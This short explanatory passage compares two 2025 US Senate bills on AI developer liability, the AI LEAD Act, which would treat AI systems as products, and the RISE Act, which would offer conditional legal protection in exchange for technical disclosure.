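Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product by classifying AI systems as products, and would let people sue over harm under federal product liability law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish specified technical information. Its effect on testing would depend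 on whether developers had to look for new dangers or only disclose the ones they already knew about.
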